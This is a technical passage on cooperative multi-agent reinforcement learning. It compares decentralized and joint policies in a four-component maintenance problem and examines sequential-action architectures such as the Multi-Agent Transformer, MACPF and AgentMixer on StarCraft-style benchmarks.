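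Index policies have trouble with such rewards even when the controller sees everything. Raman, Shi and Fang (2024), in *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, study platforms that alert volunteers to food-rescue trips, where one volunteer is enough to complete a trip. A second good volunteer adds less than the first, but an index computed in advance can't account for who else gets an alert.

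In a small example, a controller picks two of four candidates. The first two each cover items 1, 2 and 3, the third covers 1 and 2, and the fourth covers 3 and 4. If the controller ranks the candidates by how many items each one covers, it picks the first two, which together cover only three items, although the other two would cover all four.

Raman and colleagues prove that in some problems, the indices they study earn no more than a fraction (1 − γ)/(1 − γᴷ) of the optimum. With K = 10 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 15%, and it falls toward 1/K as γ approaches 1. They get better results by choosing volunteers one at a time, much as the greedy planner does with drones. The controller already had all the information, so this recovers reward lost to poor planning.

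## Maintaining a four-component system: the measured cost of decentralization

Experiments on large fleets rarely include the joint optimum, because nobody can compute it for so many agents. Bhustali and colleagues used a maintenance problem with only four agents so they could compare learned policies with a nearly optimal joint policy. They found that separate policies cost almost no more than the joint policy when the system needs all four of its components, and about 10% more when it needs only one, though much of that 10% is learning loss.

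### The maintenance problem

Each agent looks after one component, which is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step the agent does nothing, inspects the component or repairs it. Components deteriorate independently of each other, and a failed component stays failed until a repair succeeds.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance per step of going from undamaged to damaged | 18% | 28% | 21% | 28% |
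| Chance per step of going from damaged to failed | 13% | 22% | 15% | 22% |
| Cost of a repair | 50 | 30 | 80 | 90 |
| Chance that a repair works | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Cost of an inspection | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

The team also incurs a mobilization cost of 4 for sending out a crew, which gives the agents a reason to schedule their work together. The system works as long as at least k of its four components work. At each step, the team incurs a penalty of 750 times the probability that the system has failed. Costs t steps ahead are weighted by 0.8ᵗ.

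No agent sees the true condition of its component. An inspection gives the right answer 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the component and its condition, and without an inspection the agent learns nothing about that condition. Each agent therefore keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each of the three conditions, and updates it after every action and inspection. At the start, each component is undamaged with probability 0.6 and damaged with probability 0.4. A decomposable policy takes one agent's belief as input, while a joint policy takes all four.

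### The baseline and the nine learners

The baseline comes from a planner called SARSOP, which treats the team as a single decision-maker with 81 joint states and 81 joint actions. Because planning for every possible belief about 81 states is infeasible, the planner samples beliefs that good policies are likely to lead to and improves its policy at those beliefs (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008, *SARSOP*). It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value and, when time runs out, returns the best policy it has found. Bhustali and colleagues gave it 48 hours per system and then improved the resulting policy by looking one step ahead.

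Two of the nine learning algorithms are joint learners, which choose among all 81 joint actions. DCMAC is action-factored, meaning that it takes all four beliefs as input but chooses each agent's action separately. The other six learn decomposable policies. Four of these (IACC-PS, MAPPO-PS, VDN-PS and QMIX-PS) use the whole team's information in training, and two (IAC-PS and IPPO-PS) use only each agent's own. "PS" means that the agents share one network, which takes the agent's identity as an input.

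Bhustali and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times from different random seeds, running MAPPO-PS and IPPO-PS for 20 million steps and the rest for 2.5 million. They tested each run at 11 points during training, simulating 100,000 episodes of 20 steps at each point, and kept the best version. They also searched for the best simple rule of the kind engineers use: inspect at fixed intervals, start with the components most likely to have failed, and repair any that look bad enough.

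They define the price of decentralization as

(C_dec − C\*) / C\*,

where C_dec is the expected cost of the learned policy and C\* is the cost of the best centralized one. As they note, this combines the effect of restricting information and control with the errors of the learning algorithm. In the terms used so far, it is policy-class loss plus learning loss, as a share of the optimal cost.

### The price rises with redundancy

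The averages below cover the best run of each of seven algorithms, the six decomposable learners and DCMAC.

| Components needed (k) | SARSOP's cost | Average excess | Average excess in cost units | Best decomposable learner | Best joint learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 747.54 | 0.3% | 2.0 | −0.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 303.93 | 2.2% | 6.6 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 138.59 | 5.6% | 7.8 | 4.1% | 2.2% |
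| 1 | 50.41 | 10.3% | 5.2 | 6.3% | 0.8% |

The percentage excess over the optimal cost rises steadily as the system needs fewer components, partly because the optimal cost it is divided by becomes much smaller. In cost units, the excess peaks at k = 2. The −0.1% is within sampling error. When the system needs three components, five of the six decomposable learners did better than both joint learners, so a joint learner would have been a misleading baseline there.

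These are the full results for the system that needs only one component:

| Method | What each action depends on | Cost, best run | Excess | Cost, median run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SARSOP | All four beliefs | 50.41 | | |
| Joint double DQN | All four beliefs | 50.81 | 0.8% | 51.05 |
| Joint actor–critic | All four beliefs | 50.89 | 1.0% | 51.57 |
| IACC-PS | Own belief | 53.58 | 6.3% | 55.50 |
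| DCMAC | All four beliefs | 53.83 | 6.8% | 53.93 |
| MAPPO-PS | Own belief | 54.16 | 7.4% | 56.76 |
| IPPO-PS | Own belief | 54.75 | 8.6% | 55.91 |
| QMIX-PS | Own belief | 56.71 | 12.5% | 60.30 |
| IAC-PS | Own belief | 57.90 | 14.9% | 65.93 |
| VDN-PS | Own belief | 58.18 | 15.4% | 60.69 |
| Best simple rule | Ranking of all components | 70.19 | 39.2% | |

Comparing best runs, even the worst decomposable learner costs 17% less than the simple rule. The average excess of the seven algorithms rises from 10.3% with best runs to 15.9% with median runs. Two of the ten IAC-PS runs ended at a cost of 222, about the same as leaving every component alone.

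Keeping the best of many runs is reasonable for finding out how good decomposable policies can be, but the best run is a poor guide to what someone who trains a team once should expect.

### Why redundancy makes coordination harder

When the system needs every component, an agent can largely ignore its teammates. Suppose each of the other three components has failed with probability 0.1. Having component 1 working rather than failed saves 750 × 0.9³ = 547 in that step, or 94 if the probability is 0.5. Repairing component 1 costs 54 including mobilization, so the repair is worthwhile in both cases.

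If the system needs only one working component, component 1 matters only when the other three have all failed. The saving is 750 × 0.1³ = 0.75 in the first case and again 94 in the second. Whether to repair now depends on the state of the other components, which agent 1 can't see, and on what the other agents are about to do.

The two-agent repair game from earlier, in which both components have failed, shows the effect on a small scale. With the same costs as before, the team pays:

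| | System needs both | System needs one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither repairs | 20 | 20 |
| Only agent 1 repairs | 21 | 1 |
| Only agent 2 repairs | 23 | 3 |
| Both repair | 4 | 4 |

Under additive value decomposition, both agents repair in either system, because each agent's average saving from a repair is the same in both. In the second system, this wastes 3.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, try to prevent such errors by fitting the value of the best joint action more closely than the values of the others. They prove that the best joint action then gets the highest estimated value. In the repair game, though, it still only ties with "both repair", as it does under plain QMIX, however little weight the other outcomes get. Agent 2 still puts repairing first in its own ranking, so it makes the unnecessary repair.

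Policy-gradient learners have a different problem with redundancy. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 repair. In the system that needs one component, the expected cost is

20(1 − p)(1 − q) + p + 3q.

Agent 1 gains by repairing more often while q is below 0.95, and agent 2 gains by doing so while p is below 0.85. As one agent becomes reliable, the other stops repairing. With very small steps, the more expensive agent ends up doing all the repairs if q starts more than 0.1 above p. This happens for 40.5% of uniformly random starts. The team then pays 3 instead of 1, and neither agent can improve on this by changing its policy alone.

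Learning can also get stuck in the system that needs both components, because when neither agent repairs, a repair by one agent alone wastes money. Only the 2% of starts with p + q below 0.2 lead to this outcome. Averaged over random starts, the learning loss is 8% of the optimal cost in this system and 81% in the redundant one. The policy-class loss is zero in both, since the agents could agree on who repairs.

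In the four-component system, no single kind of cost explains the gap across algorithms. Bhustali and colleagues broke down the excess costs and found that some policies repair too much, some mobilize too often, and others accept too much risk.

### DCMAC's 6.8% is learning loss

DCMAC takes all four beliefs as input, and the best action-factored policy always matches the joint optimum. DCMAC's 6.8% excess is therefore learning loss, apart from any error in the baseline.

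All ten DCMAC runs cost between 53.83 and 54.16, which suggests they were stuck at much the same solution. The best run maintains only component 2, the cheapest to repair, and lets the other three fail. SARSOP and the best joint learners maintain components 1 and 2. The DCMAC result is the same kind of trap as in the two-by-two game of Zhang and colleagues.

Choosing actions jointly helped but didn't always prevent this. Four of the ten joint actor–critic runs ended at costs between 53.78 and 53.87, and the worst of them also maintained only component 2.

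Bhustali and colleagues conclude from DCMAC that centralized information alone doesn't fully resolve the coordination problems that redundancy creates. This is true of learning, but it doesn't mean that a team with centralized information has to lose anything by choosing actions separately.

### How much do separate policies have to lose?

Nobody has computed the best decomposable policy for this problem. It can't be worse than the best one found, IACC-PS at a cost of 53.58, so the policy-class loss is at most 6.3% if SARSOP's cost is right.

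The IACC-PS policy is simple enough to check by hand. Agent 1 repairs its component every five steps, starting at step 7, and agent 2 does the same starting at step 4. Agents 3 and 4 do nothing, and no agent inspects. Over the 20 steps of an evaluation, the published deterioration rates and costs give 36.7 for repairs and mobilization and 16.9 for the risk of failure, matching the reported total of 53.58 to rounding.

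If agent 2 starts one step later, at step 5, and nothing else changes, repairs and mobilization cost 32.2 and risk costs 20.2, for a total of 52.4. This policy is still decomposable, and its cost is only 4.0% above SARSOP's. At least 1.2 of IACC-PS's excess of 3.2 is therefore learning loss, and agent 2 could have removed that much without any change by its teammates.

Stopping the evaluation after 20 steps makes the later schedule look slightly better than it is, because one of agent 2's repairs falls just after the cutoff. If both schedules run forever, they cost about 55.0 and 54.2. SARSOP finds a joint policy guaranteed to cost at most 51.8 over the same unlimited period, so the better schedule costs 4.7% more than that bound.

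The true policy-class loss could be much smaller, since neither schedule uses any observations. An agent that inspected its own component could sometimes skip a repair, and the policy would still be decomposable. The experiments don't establish that the loss is above zero.

Bhustali and colleagues also gave the agents no clock, because the best centralized policy doesn't need one. Decentralization doesn't require this restriction. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) shows that the best local rule may need the time as well as the agent's own belief, because the time helps an agent predict what its teammates are doing. In the IACC-PS policy, the agents' beliefs substitute for a clock. Without inspections, a belief changes in a fixed way after each repair, so the agent can infer from it how long ago the repair was. Inspections disrupt this regularity,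 so a clock might help policies that include them.

### How good is the baseline?

SARSOP ran out of time on all four systems before its bounds met. For the system that needs one component, the bounds put the optimal cost between 43.67 and 51.82, and Bhustali and colleagues describe the lower figure as approximate. If the true optimum were 43.67, the better repair schedule would cost 24% more than the optimum instead of 4.7% more. The uncertainty in the baseline is larger than the loss from decentralization it is used to measure.

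The optimum is probably much closer to the upper end. Joint DQN, a completely different method, came within 1% of SARSOP's cost in its best run, and no learner beat SARSOP in this system. But the bounds alone don't settle whether the loss from decentralization is higher for k = 1 than for k = 2, where the lower bound is 18% below SARSOP's cost. The bounds are tightest for k = 4, at 727 and 756, so the finding that separate policies lose little is most secure there.

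The pattern also held when Bhustali and colleagues removed the mobilization cost, halved the penalty for failure, and tried systems with two and three components. SARSOP could handle at most four components. Each additional component triples the number of joint states and joint actions, so a ten-component system would have 59,049 of each.

An earlier five-component study, Bhustali and Andriotis's *Assessing the Optimality of Decentralized Inspection and Maintenance Policies* (2025), had no near-optimal baseline and could only compare learners with each other and with a simple rule. When the system needed only one working component, the best decomposable learner cost 285.64 and the joint actor–critic cost 365.51. Using the joint learner as the optimum would have given a price of decentralization of −22%.

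*IMP-MARL* (Leroy, Morato and colleagues, 2023) trained agents for similar systems with up to 100 components and compared them with expert-based rules, because no optimal policies were available. Most learners outperformed the rules, though in some settings their advantage shrank beyond 50 agents. This comparison can show that separate policies are useful, but not how much they lose compared with optimal ones. Nobody knows whether the 10% loss measured with four components grows or shrinks in a system of 100.

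## Learned team policies: correlated actions without exponential tables

The joint learners in the maintenance problem had one output for each of the 81 joint actions. With 100 components they would need 3¹⁰⁰ outputs, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A neural network can avoid this growth by choosing the agents' actions one at a time. The number of outputs then grows only linearly with the number of agents, and the actions can still depend on each other.

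### Choosing actions in sequence

The chain rule of probability splits any joint policy into n steps:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Agent 1 draws its action first, agent 2 draws after seeing it, and so on. In the diet example, the first chooser picks vodka 10% of the time and milk otherwise. The second picks pickles if it sees vodka and cereal if it sees milk. This gives exactly the intended mixture, which independent choosers can't produce.

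For ten agents with five actions each, a network with a single output layer needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 outputs, one for each joint action. If the layer before it has 64 units, the output layer has 625 million weights, which take up 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. A network that chooses the agents' actions in sequence needs ten sets of five outputs, with 3,200 weights. Training the single-layer network takes even more memory, because it computes every output for every example. For a batch of 3,200 examples, the outputs alone would fill 125 gigabytes.

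The chain rule alone saves no memory. Stored as tables, the ten rules together have about 12.2 million entries per joint state, more than the 9.8 million of the original table. The network saves memory by calculating each agent's probabilities from the earlier actions instead of looking them up. This works well when each agent's action depends on the earlier ones in a simple way. For instance, if exactly two of ten agents should act, each agent only needs to know how many of those before it have acted.

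An arbitrary joint policy has no such pattern. The deterministic table for the ten drones takes 29 gigabytes per time step. No network can represent every such table in less space, because b bits can distinguish only 2ᵇ policies. A small network can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the joint policies, and it is useful only if that fraction includes good ones.

### The Multi-Agent Transformer

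*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba et al., 2022) introduced the best-known design of this kind, the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which uses the same type of network as language models. Its encoder uses attention layers to combine all the agents' observations. Its decoder then produces the actions one at a time, each based on the encoder's output and the actions already chosen.

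In most of the StarCraft experiments the encoder and decoder had one block each, 64 units wide, which suggests a total of very roughly 100,000 weights, or less than a megabyte. The agents share these weights, so the total barely changes with the size of the team, and one network can control teams of different sizes. After training on eight StarCraft tasks, MAT won 71% of battles with 27 marines against 30 using 10% of the usual data. A network trained from scratch on the same 10% won 0.3%.

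Wen and colleagues justify choosing actions in sequence with an identity, in which the advantage of a joint action equals the sum of the agents' advantages. An agent's advantage is the amount by which its action raises the team's expected reward, given the actions already chosen and assuming that the remaining agents follow their current policies. If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action also has a positive advantage. Ten agents with five actions each then consider 50 options in total instead of 9.8 million joint actions.

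This search finds a better joint action, but not necessarily the best one. In the Climb Game, starting from random play, it leads to action 3 for agent 1 and action 2 for agent 2, which earns 6, while the best pair earns 11. As with Ye and colleagues' sequential method, the team finds the best pair only if agent 2 learns its reply to action 1 before agent 1 stops trying that action.

Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, argue that this makes MAT sensitive to the order of the agents. In their example, the team earns 100 if both agents choose B, 1 if both choose A, −100 if only agent 1 chooses B, and 0 if only agent 2 does. If agent 1 tries B early and agent 2 chooses A, agent 1 becomes less likely to try B again. This failure depends on unlucky samples. With exact gradients and both actions equally likely at the start, agent 2 learns to answer B with B 200 times as fast as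 agent 1 moves away from B, so the team soon learns to choose B together and earn 100.

Zhao and colleagues instead compute a "consensus" vector from all the observations, and all the agents use it to act at once. This removes the order and the delay of choosing actions one by one. Because the vector is a deterministic function of the observations, the agents' actions are independent given those observations, so the policy is action-factored. It can still match the joint optimum. But in a game with nothing to observe, the vector is constant, and the agents face the same local optima as independent learners. Zhao and colleagues report better results than MAT on StarCraft, robot control and football, but don't claim that their method always finds the global optimum.

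### What the agents still have to send

MAT's encoder takes every agent's observation as input at every step, so it requires the same communication as a joint table, whether a central controller runs the model or each agent runs a copy. Agents that run their own copies with a shared random seed don't have to wait for messages about earlier choices, but each copy must still compute the actions in order, with one decoder pass per agent.

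MAT avoids this delay when it updates its weights, because it already has the recorded actions and can process them all at once. However, its attention mechanism compares every agent with every other, which takes 100 comparisons for ten agents and 10,000 for 100. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaces attention with a method whose computation grows linearly with the number of agents, and reports that it performs as well as MAT. The computation needed to run Sable, a newer sequence model described in *Oryx* (2025), also grows linearly with the number of agents and doesn't increase over time. Both methods still need pooled observations.

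### Training a dependent policy and executing an independent one

Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, use the sequence only in training. Each agent has an independent rule and a correction that depends on the actions of the agents before it. The method, called MACPF, works as follows:

1. The agents choose actions in sequence, using their rules with the corrections, and store what happens.
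2. From the same stored data, the algorithm updates both the corrected rules and the independent ones.
3. After training, the agents drop the corrections and act on the independent rules alone.

Wang and colleagues prove that every dependent policy has an independent counterpart with the same expected return in every state. This is close to the earlier result that separate rules lose nothing when every agent sees the full state, and it depends on the same assumption.

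In the experiments, each agent instead reads its own history. An agent's action can then reveal what it saw, which gives the dependent policy an advantage that the theorem doesn't cover.

In the two-agent selection task, one bit of communication raised the success rate from 50% to 75%. An agent that sees whether its teammate acts gets the same bit, so no independent policy is equivalent to the resulting dependent policy.

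Wang and colleagues found no such gap on four StarCraft maps, where the dependent and independent policies won at about the same rate throughout training. Either the earlier actions carried little useful information on these maps, or the agents didn't learn to use it.

A version of MACPF trained without the corrections did worse on all four maps tested. In a game with four actions per agent and two equally good optima, MACPF's independent policy found an optimum in all five runs. QPLEX did so in three, FOP (which MACPF builds on) in two, and QMIX and MAPPO in none. MAPPO is a policy-gradient method that trains separate policies using a centralized value estimate. All these methods let each agent act alone, so the differences in their results are learning loss.

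The same is true of the wider StarCraft comparison, which covered 18 maps with five runs per method. MACPF matched or beat the best of the other methods on 16 maps. The next best, MAPPO, was among the leaders on nine. On the map where MACPF stood out most from other value-decomposition methods, it won 69% of battles and QMIX won none. But MAPPO won 58% there, and MACPF's runs had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

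### When copying a joint policy fails

A simpler approach is to train the best joint policy first and then teach each agent to copy its part. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentMixer* why this can go wrong, using an example in which two robots must each cross through one of two passages. Each passage fits two small robots or one big one, and passage 1 is shorter. An expert who sees both sizes sends both robots through passage 1 if both are small, and otherwise separates them.

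Suppose each robot is big half the time, and the expert gives robot 1 the short passage whenever it separates the robots. Robot 1 can copy the expert perfectly by always taking passage 1. But when robot 2 is small, the expert sends it through passages 1 and 2 half the time each, depending on robot 1's size. If robot 2 copies those frequencies without seeing robot 1's size, the robots jam in one episode out of eight.

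If jams are worse than detours, the best separate rules always keep the robots apart. Robot 2 then makes an unnecessary detour only when both robots are small, which happens in a quarter of episodes. This detour is the policy-class loss. The jams from copying are learning loss, which the robots avoid if they train to act on only what they can see.

Li and colleagues prove that copying works if separate policies can reproduce the optimal joint policy exactly, which requires the policy-class loss to be zero. Their method, AgentMixer, trains the joint and separate policies together. A network that receives the full state modifies the agents' policies, but the most probable joint action must consist of the agents' own most probable actions. For continuous actions, each agent's policy sets its average action, and the network sets only how much the action varies randomly around that average. The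 shared information therefore guides exploration, and the agents can act without it later.

The method comes with a theorem that its policies are an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, but the theorem gives little information about the loss. The proof defines ε as the gap between the learned joint policy and the best one, so ε can be large. The proof also treats two policies as equal because they have the same most probable action, although their other probabilities can differ.

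AgentMixer also takes longer to train than MAPPO or MAT. On SMACv2, a more random successor to the original StarCraft benchmark, ten million steps took AgentMixer 9 hours with five agents and 17 with ten. MAPPO took 5.5 and 6.7 hours, and MAT took 5.4 and 9.9. The extra time applies only to training, since AgentMixer's agents later act separately.

Better exploration doesn't always require correlated actions. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) constructs a game in which each agent picks a real number and the team reaches a goal state only if all the agents succeed at once. An agent can succeed only by picking a number near −0.5. If each agent explores with a bell curve initially centered on zero, then under the paper's assumptions the chance that a team of n agents ever reaches the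 goal is at most 0.45ⁿ, or about 20% for two agents and 0.03% for ten. In a test with two agents, policies that could have several peaks learned to earn a high reward. The agents chose independently with both kinds of policy. A narrow bell curve around −0.5 would also have worked, but the bell-curve agents didn't explore enough to find it.

### Correlating only some of the agents

A team can also let each agent see the actions of only a few others. *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes such policies with a directed graph, in which an edge from agent 1 to agent 2 means that agent 2 sees agent 1's action before choosing. The policy is a product of separate rules if the graph has no edges, and it can represent any joint policy if there is an edge between every pair of agents.

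The number of edges largely determines the memory a table needs. For ten agents with five actions each:

| Graph | Edges | Numbers stored per joint state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edges | 0 | 50 |
| Five linked pairs | 5 | 150 |
| Two fully linked groups of five | 20 | 7,810 |
| Every pair linked | 45 | 12.2 million |

*Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents that are fully linked within each group, with no edges between groups. When every agent sees the full state, edges only make an optimum easier to find. The paper proves that gradient ascent with a suitable penalty comes close to the joint optimum if both the reward and the transition probabilities are nearly sums of one term per group.

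The condition on transitions generally fails even when agents move independently, because the probability of the next joint state is then a product of separate probabilities, which generally can't be written as a sum. In the paper's five-agent test game, each agent's next state depends only on its own action, yet splitting the agents into groups of two and three left an error of 0.48 in the fitted transition probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this error alone adds more than 5,000 to the bound on the loss, even though no policy can earn more than 10.

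The experimental results were better than the bound suggests. Over 50 random starts with five agents, the fully linked team and a split into groups of one and four did best, followed by a split into groups of two and three, with unlinked agents last. Agents in every configuration saw the full state, so the differences are learning loss. With three agents, a split into groups of one and two did slightly worse than unlinked agents.

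For larger problems, Chen and colleagues choose the groups during the episode, mostly by linking agents that are near each other. They compared this with full, random and empty graphs in three environments:

- In a coordination game with five agents and 60 seeds, the chosen groups did about as well as the full graph. The random graph did about as well as no edges.
- In a message-sending task with ten agents and 60 seeds, all four ended up at similar rewards, but the chosen groups and the full graph learned fastest.
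- In a hunting game with 15 predators and ten seeds, the chosen groups did best and the full graph did worst.

The full graph can represent every policy that the others can, so its poor result with 15 agents must come from learning. Because these agents act on local observations, an edge also passes on some information about what a teammate saw. The random graphs had as many edges as the chosen groups allowed but gained little in the first and third environments, so extra information from arbitrary teammates wasn't enough.

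### What happens with one output per joint action

de Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025), in *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, tested the design that sequential policies are meant to avoid. They trained one central controller over all joint actions with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and compared it with agents that each used PPO separately.

In simple games with two to seven agents and two to eight actions each, the central controller did better than the separate learners when given enough training, up to 200 million steps. The largest game has 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, joint actions. In the Climb Game and a version for more agents, the controller escaped the inferior solutions that trapped the separate learners. In a game that tests only whether agents can find the single rewarded combination of actions, the separate learners explored about as well as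 the controller.

On more complex tasks, the controller was competitive in a foraging game with three or four agents. It did worse than the alternatives in a robotic warehouse with two or four agents, and in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of StarCraft battles, with five. The charts of peak memory have no units, but their scales run from about 245 to 275 for foraging, 250 to 275 for the warehouse, and 1,000 to 4,000 for SMAX. Much of the jump comes from the number of joint actions, which rises from 1,296 for four agents with six actions each to 100,000 for five agents with ten each.

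The controller used about as much memory in the warehouse as in foraging, so memory can't explain its poor warehouse results. De Kock and colleagues attribute them to low sample efficiency, meaning the controller needs too much experience to learn. A sequential policy would remove most of the memory problem in SMAX, but it would still have to learn from a limited number of battles.

### Comparisons on StarCraft and newer benchmarks

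In the StarCraft benchmarks, each agent controls one unit, and the team tries to defeat a computer-controlled army. Across the 15 maps that Wen and colleagues tested in 2022, MAT won an average of 98.6% of battles and MAPPO won 92.7%. But MAT used all the agents' observations during the battles, while each MAPPO agent used only its own, so the difference reflects both the extra information and differences in learning.

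MAT-Dec, a version that keeps the encoder but chooses each agent's action separately, comes closer to a fair test. Wen and colleagues describe its agents as fully decentralized, but Li and colleagues, who used MAT-Dec in a comparison, say it still receives the whole team's observations. If so, MAT and MAT-Dec have the same information, and the difference between them is learning loss.

| Comparison | Agents | Seeds | Result | Same information when acting? |
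| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAT and MAPPO on StarCraft (Wen and colleagues) | 2–27 | — | 98.6% and 92.7% | No |
| MAT and MAT-Dec on StarCraft (Wen and colleagues) | 2–27 | — | 98.6% and 94.8% | Apparently |
| Dependent and independent MACPF on StarCraft (Wang and colleagues) | Varies | 5 | About equal | No, dependent agents also see earlier actions |
| MAT and MAT-Dec on SMACv2 (Li and colleagues) | 5 or 10 | 5 | 49% and 45% | Yes |
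| MAT and AgentMixer on SMACv2 (Li and colleagues) | 5 or 10 | 5 | 49% and 59% | No, only MAT pools observations |
| Central and separate PPO on SMAX (de Kock and colleagues) | 5 | — | Separate did better | No |
| Full graph and no edges in the hunting game (Chen and colleagues) | 15 | 10 | No edges did better | No, linked agents also see earlier actions |

Choosing in sequence scored about four points higher on both versions of StarCraft, though on SMACv2 MAT-Dec did better than MAT on two of the six maps, by 20 points on one of them. The result is clearer in the Climb Game, where there is nothing to observe. In Li and colleagues' test, MAT found the best pair of actions and MAT-Dec did not.

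AgentMixer's lead over MAT is more surprising because its agents have less information. The best joint policy would score at least as high as AgentMixer, so MAT's average learning loss on SMACv2 was at least about ten points.

Li and colleagues also gave MAPPO's agents the full state during battles, and the win rate hardly changed. A better learner might gain more from the full state, so this result doesn't establish their conclusion that global information isn't important for learning on SMACv2. The original SMAC benchmark is an even weaker test of the value of information, since a policy that observes only the timestep can win a fair number of battles on many of its maps.

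Training time can matter more than any of these choices. On a map where six units fight eight, MAPPO won 13% of battles after two million steps in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 88% after ten million in Wen and colleagues'. On another, with eight units against nine, it won 14% after two million steps and 84% after 20 million. The experiments may differ in other ways, but both gaps are far larger than the four-point gap between MAT and MAT-Dec.

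More recent work often takes the joint design for granted. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Sable to collect data for foraging, warehouse, routing and SMAX tasks, then trains three algorithms on it. All three use the same Sable network and differ mainly in their training objective, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of joint execution. A direct test would train the same network twice, once with each agent able to use its teammates' observations during execution and once without, on tasks small enough to compute the joint optimum.
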